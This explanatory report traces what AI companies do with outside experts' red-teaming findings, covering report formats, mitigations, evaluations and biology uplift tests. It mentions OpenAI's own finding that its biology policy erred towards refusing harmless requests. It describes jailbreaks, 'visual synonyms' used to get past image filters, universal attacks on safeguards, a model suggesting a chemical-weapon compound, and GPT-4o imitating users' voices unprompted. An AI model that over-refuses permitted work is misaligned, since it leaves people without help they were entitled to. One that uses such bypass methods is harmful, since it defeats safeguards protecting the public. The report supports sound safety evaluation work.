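# What happens to outside experts' findings after an AI model has been red-teamed

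## Who are the outside experts, and what do they hand over?

Red teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI model, or a product built on one, produce harmful or faulty behaviour. Company staff and security specialists do much of this work, but AI companies also recruit people from other professions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders to test major releases since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives as one reason that some risks are hard to assess without knowledge of medicine, law or the politics of a region.

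An outside expert is a tester who does not work for the company and is recruited for knowledge of a field other than machine learning. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) draws a similar distinction when it sorts earlier studies by participant, separating domain experts from expert red-teamers and crowdworkers. Outside experts report their findings to the company, which decides what to do with them after testing ends. It may retrain the model, add a filter, write a new test, change its rules, limit the release, print a warning, or do nothing that outsiders can see.

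### Where a company can change a model

Companies train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. In post-training, also called fine-tuning, the company uses examples and human ratings to train it towards the answers the company wants, including refusals. The company can act on a fault at either stage, by removing material from the pre-training text or by training the model to respond differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that most of the effective work comes after pre-training, because filtering the text cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

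The company can also change the product it builds around the trained model. It can add a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the company can block or review some of them. The company also sets usage rules for customers and enforces them by monitoring accounts. OpenAI made changes at all these levels for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI cut some erotic material from the pre-training text, trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice, and built classifiers to help enforce its usage rules.

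Release terms specify who gets the model, when, and with which features. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a preview for a small group of partners, a limit the US government had requested, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed in advance to apply stronger safeguards.

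A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe the model's testing, risks and safeguards. Much of the public evidence about experts' findings comes from these cards, so the company that received a finding is often the only one to report what happened to it.

### Red teaming, expert probing and independent evaluation

Outsiders test models in several roles, and the term "red teaming" often covers all of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates these roles and uses the term more narrowly, for work that stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for evaluations, which are repeatable tests with a scoring rule that the company can run on successive models.

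In expert probing, specialists bring their own realistic tasks and fill in a survey on how much the model helped. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both released in the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer even harmful requests. The experts devised biological scenarios that ran from start to finish, then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Because experts in this role have no refusals to get past, they hand over judgements about what the model can do.

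In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a capability or a risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. METR's staff specialise in AI evaluation, so their work is included here for comparison with that of clinicians or lawyers. METR published a report under its own name after OpenAI reviewed it, whereas an individual expert's findings usually reach the public, if at all, through the company's system card.

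OpenAI also describes methodology review, in which outsiders check the company's own experiments instead of running new ones. In November 2026 it added "embedded assessors", staff from four AI safety and research organisations. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the actual access much narrower.

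### The GPT-4 red team

The best-documented exercise with outside experts, OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, predates these distinctions. In August 2022, OpenAI finished training the model and began recruiting people to "qualitatively probe, adversarially test, and generally provide feedback", a description that mixes probing with red teaming. It engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education and healthcare.

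*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a *Financial Times* article, drew on interviews with more than a dozen of the experts. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 people, OpenAI paid $50,000 to $200,000 for between 500 and 2,000 hours of testing, or at most about a year's work for one full-time employee.

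Murgia's article names fourteen testers. Ten were based in the United States, three in Britain or Spain, and one, the lawyer Boru Gollo, in Nairobi. Gollo was the only African on the team. The fourteen included a computational chemist, a researcher on labour markets, a community-college English teacher and at least five people who studied AI for a living. None was a clinician, although OpenAI counted healthcare among the fields it had approached. So only some of the "50 experts" mentioned in later accounts were outside experts in the strict sense.

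OpenAI acknowledged that its testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It added that its way of finding testers favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about. This matters because faults in areas nobody examines produce no findings for the company to act on.

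### The Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers, so that it would not have to recruit afresh before each major release. Its call for applications listed 26 fields of interest, from anthropology and child safety to steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text). OpenAI asked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for fluency in more than one language, and for people from varied regions and from groups underrepresented in such work. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI.

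A member might work as few as five to ten hours in a year and could not expect to test every model. OpenAI would choose members for each project, pay them for their time and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Between projects, members could discuss red teaming practice and findings with one another.

The announcement doesn't say how many members the Network has, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure since. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. An early version of OpenAI's page mentioned possible new rounds "in the near future", but the copy online on 19 November 2026 still gave the 2023 closing date.

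There are indirect signs that the Network has been active. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that takes in and produces speech. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. The system card lists their self-reported fields, which match the Network's 26 fields exactly, in the same order. OpenAI probably drew many of these testers from the Network, or at least reused its application form. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, links to the Network in describing how one of its staff tested GPT-4o and three products that OpenAI released in early 2025: Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. His work shows that OpenAI was still using outside security testers at that point, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's clinicians or lawyers.

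The Red Teaming Network is harder to trace after that. OpenAI's November 2025 account of its outside collaborations mentions "structured red teaming efforts", two government institutes, a Global Physician Network and a council on well-being, but not the network by name. Outside testing did continue. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes an open contest that OpenAI was running in August 2025, with a $500,000 prize pool for new faults in two of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to external jailbreak testing, in which outsiders try to get past the model's refusals. It is unknown whether the people recruited in 2023 still take part.

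### What a finding contains

OpenAI usually asks its red teamers to write up results in a set format. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements: the prompt and the model's output, or a whole conversation; a category; a risk level, such as low, medium or high; and notes on how the tester chose that level, with any context a reader would need. For medicine, they suggest testers examine the model's limitations, over-confident answers and invented citations.

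In the invented example below, a family doctor tests a general-purpose chatbot. In a real report, the first two entries would contain the exact words.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A patient who takes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, every morning asks whether she can swallow her calcium tablet at the same time. |
| Output | The chatbot answers that this is fine and will make both easier to remember. It cites a national thyroid guideline. |
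| Category | Medicine: wrong advice on combining medicines; invented citation. |
| Risk level | Medium. |
| Reason for the level | Calcium reduces the absorption of levothyroxine, so patients should take them about four hours apart. The harm is slow and reversible, but the answer sounds certain and a patient would have no reason to check it. The guideline does not exist. |
| Context | The error appeared in three of five attempts. When the question came from a "doctor", the answer was correct. |

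Anyone can rerun the prompt, but the expert's knowledge is needed mostly to explain the risk level, because an engineer who read only the exchange would see a polite, fluent answer. The contrast between patient and doctor in the context helps the company choose the wording for a retest, a second try at the same fault after a change to the model. Five attempts are far too few to estimate how often patients would meet the error. The answer contains nothing that a content rule would normally forbid, so the company must first decide whether it counts as a fault.

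The testing tool also affects what experts hand over. OpenAI has given testers access through a programming interface, the ordinary product, and special platforms that show several outputs side by side with preset questions. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen guides people through specific tasks and yields tidier data.

All of this is one company's practice. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, proposed a standard "AI Flaw Report" for independent researchers and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. They pointed out that researchers who report a flaw often tell only one company, though other companies' models may have the same flaw. The doctor's finding about calcium likewise reaches only the company that hired her.

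### How the version tested limits a finding

The doctor's report doesn't include the version of the model she used, which determines how much the report can prove. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Version tested | What a finding can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | What the model can do underneath, early enough to influence training | Whether the released product will behave the same way |
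| With some safeguards | Whether the refusals trained so far hold | The effect of later training and of filters not yet built |
| With model and product safeguards, before release | Whether refusals and filters hold together | The effect of monitoring and account bans, which may be missing |
| The released product | What users actually meet | What earlier testing could have prevented, since users already have access |

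Early access also has a practical drawback. GPT-4 straight out of pre-training was too awkward for the domain experts to use well, so OpenAI based much of its published analysis on "GPT-4-early", a version fine-tuned enough to follow instructions but with few safeguards.

GPT-4o changed while testers were working on it. Ten people began on early versions in March 2024, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, which ended in June with near-final versions in the iPhone app. Over the model's development, its rate of correctly refusing to identify a speaker by voice rose from 83 to 98 per cent. A tester could have truthfully reported in March that the model had named a stranger from a recording, even though the released product would probably refuse the same request.

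A fault can also remain in the model while the product hides it. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI trained it on approved voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the voice deviates from them, but acknowledged that the weakness remained in the model. A tester with access to the model alone could still hear the imitation, while a tester using the app would only notice that the conversation had ended. A classifier for dangerous content would be unlikely to stop a reply as mild as the calcium error, so that error will probably reach patients unless later training corrects it.

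Findings from a helpful-only model need the most careful reading because they indicate what the model could contribute if every safeguard failed, but cannot establish that the public product would do the same. A refusal from the public product is also weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Even experts who test a model close to release may not test the final version. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers are AI and security specialists, found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. A month later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended that outside evaluators state exactly which model, tools and safeguards they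 had tested. An individual expert can do so only with the company's help, because the company chooses which version she tests.

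## What does a company do with a finding once testing ends?

Suppose the family doctor has sent in her report about calcium and levothyroxine. According to the white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff then decide whether the chatbot's answer breaks an existing policy, whether the policies should change, and whether the example is worth keeping as a test. This is OpenAI's fullest account of the process, and it takes up little more than a page. Ahmad and colleagues give no deadlines, do not say who decides, and publish no figures on how many findings get past each step.

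### From a report to a decision

OpenAI says in a shorter public summary, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), that it checks the quality of red teamers' data before reusing it in automated evaluations, but it gives no criteria. In the doctor's case, staff would presumably rerun the prompt, look for the guideline that the chatbot cited, and see whether other testers had reported the same mistake. Because the model version is missing, they could not tell from a correct answer whether a later version had fixed the error or the chatbot had happened to get it right this time.

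Staff then ask whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the output violates it. OpenAI's policies draw on its usage rules for customers, the categories of harmful content in its moderation tool, and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Working instructions for a bomb plainly break a rule, but for the calcium answer, staff would have only a general expectation of accuracy to apply.

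If no policy applies, OpenAI can write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. It might correct the single error by having the chatbot mention the four-hour gap whenever someone asks about these two medicines. It might instead have the chatbot refer everyone who asks about combining medicines to a pharmacist, which would change many harmless conversations. Red teamers also report problems that content rules rarely address, such as worse performance for some groups of users or a product that is irritating to use.

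Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and companies can disagree about what is acceptable, and in their account the company decides. Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, interviewed Paul Röttger, a GPT-4 tester who had co-founded a company that makes software for detecting toxic content. Röttger said discussion centred on "awful but lawful" material, and he questioned how private companies make such decisions with little outside oversight.

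### Choosing a mitigation

A company that accepts a finding must still decide where to fix the problem. The fastest option is often to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation in its app. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt on its chat site, claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for later models. Whoever found the problems, the prompt change reached fewer users than retraining would have, because claude.ai's instructions don't apply when other businesses build the model into their own products.

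A company may need more than one change to address a finding. Testers of early versions of DALL-E 3, the image generator OpenAI released in 2023, got round its safeguards with what the company calls visual synonyms. For example, a request for "red liquid" can produce a picture of what looks like blood. OpenAI concluded in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that filters on requests were weak against this trick, so it combined them with lists of blocked terms, refusals by ChatGPT, changes to the training data and a classifier that inspects the finished picture.

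The timing of a finding also limits how a company can respond. A report that arrives a week before release can lead to a new filter, a changed instruction or a delay, but there is hardly time for another round of training. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. They found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red teaming less effective, and they recommended doing it throughout development. Only one of the 17 was a domain expert, so the study is better evidence about organisations than about experts.

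### How a few prompts become a large test

Outside testing is expensive, but an expert's prompt costs almost nothing to run again on the next model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning the results of outside testing into evaluations to get more use from them. Their most detailed example is DALL-E 3.

Inside ChatGPT, a request for a picture does not go straight to DALL-E 3. GPT-4 reads the request first, then either refuses it or writes a more detailed prompt for the image generator. OpenAI can therefore test this stage by examining text, without producing a picture. The process works as follows:

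1. Red teamers explore the system freely and find gaps. For DALL-E 3, the gaps included misleading images, ways of obtaining sexually explicit pictures, and self-harm imagery.
2. OpenAI selects some of these areas and uses the red teamers' prompts as seeds, or models for further prompts.
3. GPT-4 writes synthetic prompts based on the seeds, which makes the set much larger.
4. The version of GPT-4 that serves DALL-E 3 receives each prompt and refuses it, rewrites it or passes it on.
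5. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, checks the result against the policy. A refusal passes, and so does a rewrite that removes enough of the problem.
6. Staff compare the results across versions of the system.

One of OpenAI's published examples shows what such a test can measure and what it can miss. ChatGPT received a synthetic prompt for a picture of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, and it replaced his name with "a political leader". A classifier that read only the text could reasonably pass this rewrite. But OpenAI included the example to illustrate that the early image generator sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt had not named, which the company could catch only by looking at the pictures.

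In a separate evaluation, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures, then used classifiers and human reviewers to identify the faces in the resulting images. Public figures appeared in 2.5 per cent of the images from the early version of the image model and in none from the released version.

OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from early users, chosen because they had been likely to produce pictures of public figures. About 0.7 per cent still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent, the image component blocked another 29.0 per cent, and the rest produced pictures without public figures.

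These users' requests were less explicit than GPT-4's, which may explain why a few of them still got through. Red teamers had already found that they could get a public figure's likeness by hinting at the person's identity. A model can therefore score perfectly on synthetic prompts that name people outright, even though those prompts don't test the method an expert discovered. Someone who understands the original finding needs to check that the synthetic prompts still test it.

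It is also hard to tell how much the outside testers contributed to the DALL-E 3 evaluations. In the 2023 system card, OpenAI named early users and GPT-4 as the two main sources of test prompts. A year later, Ahmad and colleagues added that red teamers' prompts were used as seeds in selected areas. Both accounts can be true if GPT-4 generated its prompts from those seeds, but OpenAI has not published the number of seeds or identified the areas.

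Companies use some findings to choose an evaluation's topic rather than to supply its prompts. During GPT-4's red teaming, testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. This prompted OpenAI to study the broader question of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message so that another could recover it.

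### The imitated voice

GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices is documented more fully, from its discovery to a published score. In one test the model shouted "No!" and then continued its sentence in a voice like the tester's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with uncovering the fault, but they do not identify the tester or give their profession. The case is good evidence about OpenAI's process, but it says little about the value of specialist knowledge because anyone listening could have noticed the fault.

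The fault related to a risk OpenAI already recognised, that a model able to copy a voice could help with fraud or impersonation. Because the user had not asked for an imitation, Ahmad and colleagues also treat the fault as a user experience problem. In their view, an assistant should keep the voice it starts with. OpenAI could test for this behaviour.

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o using recordings of the approved voices as examples of ideal answers. OpenAI's voice classifier runs while the model is speaking, and in the company's internal evaluation the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation. The test included other approved voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and a range of human recordings.

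OpenAI reported the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Language | Precision | Recall | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 | If 96 conversations deviate, the classifier stops all 96 and wrongly stops 4 others. |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 | If 95 conversations deviate, the classifier stops all 95 and wrongly stops 5 others. |

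Precision depends on how common the fault is, so these scores are not enough to work out how many users would have a normal conversation cut off. OpenAI did not give the proportion of deviating conversations in its test. If it was half, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4 per cent of the normal ones. If only 100 out of 100,000 real conversations deviated, the same classifier would stop all 100, along with about 4,200 normal ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it was cutting off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English and called this a problem of quality and usability.

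The perfect recall score is limited too, because it applies only to the samples OpenAI chose, and the company did not define how different a voice must be to count as a meaningful deviation. Still, few findings have such a complete public record, although OpenAI did not report whether the person who first heard the fault tried it again.

### Trying the fault again

Röttger was able to test GPT-4 again after reporting harmful answers to OpenAI. He had given it prompts such as a request for an al-Qaeda recruitment message. When he later entered the same prompt, GPT-4 refused, according to Smith. Röttger specialised in detecting toxic content, so he was closer to AI research than a doctor or lawyer would be.

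His account shows that the model's behaviour changed after he reported the problem, but not that his report caused the change. OpenAI was already training GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, and other testers may have reported similar answers. Repeating the same wording is also an easy test to pass, because a model may learn to refuse one phrasing and still answer another.

Chance also complicates retesting. If a chatbot makes the calcium error 60 per cent of the time, it will give five correct answers in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, so five correct answers after a mitigation would be reasonable evidence of improvement. But if the original error rate was 5 per cent, it would still give five correct answers in a row 77 per cent of the time without any mitigation. Retesting the rare errors the doctor found therefore takes far more attempts than retesting the common ones.

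A mitigation can also create a new fault. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations track the issues they find, rank them by risk, mitigate them and verify that the fixes do not introduce new problems. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, it also measured how often the model answered when it should, for instance by naming Abraham Lincoln as the source of a famous line. Correct answers to such requests rose from 70 to 83 per cent, and the model also became better at refusing to identify voices.

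OpenAI's security testing offers a more recent comparison. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company ran regression tests, which repeat old attacks on a new model to see whether earlier fixes still hold. In the system card, OpenAI reported "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". Earlier cybersecurity jailbreaks did not lead to a qualifying attack on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit known software flaws. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed to produce a successful exploit.

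New searches did find jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued testing them.

Two days before the card appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the purpose of this work more broadly, as making sure that all jailbreaks from previous testing periods "remain covered". The card's result applies only to the jailbreaks that were evaluated, and the card does not give their number. The word "material" also leaves room for small regressions. Still, the card is clear evidence that OpenAI keeps some old findings and tries them on new models.

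Those findings came from a security programme that relied heavily on automated attackers. Four private red-teaming firms also tested Astra's safeguards. OpenAI asked them for full records of their attacks so that it could reproduce any problem, and it tracked the status of each finding and its fix. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the severity criteria. OpenAI describes no comparable tracking for reports from doctors or lawyers, although it runs health evaluations on successive models.

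Old tests can also lose their value. OpenAI now uses harder conversations from real use in its safety evaluations because models had nearly reached the top score on some earlier tests. An expert's prompt could remain in such a test for years without helping to distinguish better models from worse ones.

### What other companies publish

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) gives a more detailed account of one complete cycle. It describes "Policy Vulnerability Testing", the company's name for in-depth testing with outside experts on subjects its usage rules cover. One partner was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation.

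The experts asked ordinary questions, such as which identification Ohio voters could use, and then moved on to more hostile attempts. They recorded the model's answers and the correct or preferred ones. After each round, they met Anthropic staff to discuss the results and decide which problems to address first. An expert at such a meeting can object if engineers misunderstand her finding or choose a fix that would not work. Ahmad and colleagues describe no such meeting at OpenAI.

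The experts found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about voting. Anthropic and its partners identified about ten remedies. The company also gave a language model some of the experts' questions and had it write more than 700 questions about how elections are run in the European Union. Staff reviewed a random sample of 64 and judged 89 per cent to be relevant extensions of the experts' work.

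Anthropic published results for two of the remedies. It added Claude's knowledge cutoff date to the system prompt so that the model could warn users that its answer might be out of date, and reported a 47.2 per cent improvement in how Claude handled this. It also rewarded Claude during fine-tuning for referring people to authoritative sources, and reported a 10.4 per cent improvement.

The evidence is stronger for the system prompt instructions than for the extra fine-tuning. Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus with and without its system prompt, which helps to isolate the effect of the instructions. To assess the fine-tuning, it compared Claude 3 Opus with the older Claude 2. Those models differed in many ways, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole improvement.

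The same work led Anthropic to clarify its usage rules on elections and to retrain the classifier that helps enforce them. The company also added a banner directing American users to TurboVote, a voting information service. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) links that banner specifically to the company's testing with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

By 2026, Claude could search the web, and Anthropic had changed its test to check whether Claude did so when someone asked about an election. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes more than 600 prompts for the American midterm elections, made from over 200 questions in three variations each. The company was still concerned about outdated information, but a web search could now supply a current answer.

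*What is Red Teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provides case studies of Microsoft and Google for comparison. More than 50 Microsoft specialists tested Bing Chat, the company's first product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds. They documented their results and worked with the teams responsible for measurement and mitigation. Microsoft built larger test sets from their examples, much as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3.

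These specialists worked for Microsoft, so they were not outside experts. The company had also given a small group of national security specialists access to the original GPT-4 model and interviewed them about its risks. Microsoft's account includes no scores from before or after a mitigation and does not describe what ultimately happened to any single finding.

Google DeepMind's case study is about automated testing. One language model wrote questions designed to provoke Gopher, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and a scoring model judged the answers. The researchers collected about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, but the case study does not describe any outside experts or later changes to Gopher. The collection contains no case from Meta.

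### The possible outcomes

A finding can have more than one outcome. The imitated voice led OpenAI to retrain GPT-4o, add a filter, evaluate it and warn about the remaining weakness in the system card. A company can also limit a feature as a precaution. During a small trial of GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing, to reduce the risk of copying music. Expert advice can also help a company loosen a filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote a classifier's rules to allow more harmless requests and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.

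The table lists the outcomes and the public evidence that would support each one. A new evaluation does not by itself make a fault less common, so it counts as a mitigation only if the company also acts on the results.

| Outcome | What the company does | Public evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains the model to behave differently | Scores on the same test before and after, with few other changes to the model |
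| Filter or other product change | Adds or adjusts a classifier, a list of blocked terms, a system prompt or a feature of the app | A description of the change, with figures for what it catches and what it wrongly blocks |
| New evaluation | Builds a repeatable test from the expert's prompts or on the same topic | A stated link between the finding and the test, and scores for successive models |
| Usage rule | Changes what customers may do with the model | Dated versions of the rules with different wording |
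| Limit on release | Delays the model, restricts who can use it or withholds a feature | A delay or restriction that the company attributes to the finding |
| Warning | Tells users or readers of the system card about a remaining fault | A specific description of the fault |
| Nothing visible | Rejects the finding, loses it, or acts without telling the public | No published change that outsiders can connect to the finding |

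## What happened to findings about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

### A chemist's warning about GPT-4

Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, was one of GPT-4's red teamers. He used the model to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He also connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, which it used to find a place to have the compound made. White told Murgia that GPT-4 would speed up chemistry for everyone, but that there was already a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

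Murgia reported that OpenAI used the red team's findings to retrain GPT-4 and keep results like White's out of the public version. This fits the refusal training described in the GPT-4 system card. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...* (Gaulkin, 2023) quoted a more cautious passage from the same card, in which OpenAI wrote that it had reduced harmful answers about weapons through technical changes and enforcement, but that "many risks still remain". Neither journalist says whether White tried his request again, so it is unclear how much his report contributed to the retraining.

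Refusal training could address only part of White's warning, because some of the danger came from the tools. In March 2023 OpenAI began offering plug-ins that let ChatGPT search live websites and use other companies' services. The company said it had tested them before launch, but Gaulkin could not find out whether the weapons experts had been able to use them.

Another tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, was less alarmed. She spent about ten hours on GPT-4, mostly on a version without safety training, looking at hacking, disinformation and attacks on military systems. She wanted to know whether anything made the model much more dangerous than Google. She found its step-by-step detail "a little bit novel" but told Gaulkin she "didn't think it was that scary."

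### Biologists test models without refusals

Kahn's comparison with Google was an early way of asking about uplift, which is now the main question in this kind of testing. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person beyond what they could already do with the internet and other resources. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in late 2024, it gave six biologists a week to answer long questions about biological risk with the model's help. According to OpenAI, all six said that o1 sped up their searches, but only two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online.

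OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent.

In a survey afterwards, the experts gave the model an average of about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the potentially dangerous tasks they attempted. It answered questions about biology and laboratory methods almost as well as a specialist, but did worse at operating software, partly because of technical glitches. The experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience to benefit most. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work.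 The experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

OpenAI also gave people without a biology background one-hour quizzes on two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5 per cent with the model and 44.7 per cent without it. On the other, it was 36.9 per cent with the model and 37.8 per cent without it. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. The quiz-takers also used a version with safeguards, whereas the seven experts used one without refusals, so the two results don't contradict each other.

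The results of later studies with novices also depend on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. However, a randomised trial of mid-2025 models in a physical laboratory found no substantial increase in novices' completion of complex procedures.

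OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, making it the company's first product with that classification. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but was acting as a precaution. OpenAI later wrote that the expert probing had been part of the overall assessment, but did not say how much weight it gave the seven surveys relative to the other tests.

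Experts had a more visible effect on what the safeguards cover. OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology to describe how someone might misuse the product. The High threshold concerns novices, but the specialists pointed out that the model might also directly help people who already had expertise. OpenAI says it addressed this scenario too before launch.

OpenAI says it also reported the probing of GPT-5 in that model's system card, published in August 2025. The card's biology sections give no separate results for such a panel, so the numbers of experts and hours are available only for ChatGPT agent.

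### Biologists attack the safeguards

OpenAI ran separate red teaming exercises in which biologists tried to get past the safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, it recruited 16 people with relevant PhDs from the Red Teaming Network, so the network was still active in mid-2025. They chose from scoring guides based on routes to a biological weapon and tried to score as highly as they could. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) hired 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks over ten days. About half were experienced red teamers, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology.

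| | Probing of ChatGPT agent | Red teaming of ChatGPT agent | Red teaming of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 | 16 | 19 |
| Time | 3–5 hours each | Not published | About 380 hours in total |
| Version | No refusals | Trained refusals and early filters | The version for software developers |
| Material handed over | Survey answers | 179 submissions | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks |
| Most serious reports | Not applicable | 16 above OpenAI's internal risk threshold | 3 that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development |
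| OpenAI's response | Considered the results when it classified the product | Fixed each problem or ruled that the content was allowed | Said its output filter would have blocked all 3 |

OpenAI dealt with all 16 serious ChatGPT agent submissions before release, but did not publish how many it fixed and how many it decided to allow. The testers had marked 110 of the 179 submissions as unsafe. At least 94 of those fell below OpenAI's threshold, and the card does not report what happened to them individually. Another 25 submissions described the model as too cautious about harmless biology. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy erred towards refusing too much, but reported no specific change in response.

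OpenAI built a test set from difficult prompts that the biologist testers had written, and ran it without the product's filters to see how often training alone produced a safe answer. ChatGPT agent answered safely 87.9 per cent of the time. Three weeks later, OpenAI published results on the same set for GPT-5's main reasoning model, which answered safely 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for the older model o3. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept and reused the experts' prompts, although the scores don't show which prompts led to further training.

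OpenAI relies on its filters to catch most of the remaining unsafe answers. A first classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model, the output filter, checks whether the answer is safe to show. On a deliberately difficult test, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, the output filter caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of its alarms were false. It might well have stopped the answers in the three serious GPT-5 reports, but it would not catch everything a determined expert could produce.

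The UK's AI Security Institute reported seven universal attacks, each of which could get past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had patched all seven. The institute's testers had seen internal policies and the filter model's reasoning, and they worked with OpenAI over four rounds of attacks and repairs. The card is less clear about what happened to the 16 biologists' findings.

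OpenAI also used the exercise to test its enforcement. It sent two days of the red teamers' conversations through its normal system for detecting misuse. Every active tester appeared in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned the testers' accounts.

### How a threshold turns judgement into a decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model reaches the capability threshold for level 3, or ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

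The policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has not established that the model is far enough below it. An expert can therefore influence the decision by raising reasonable doubt, without proving that the model is dangerous.

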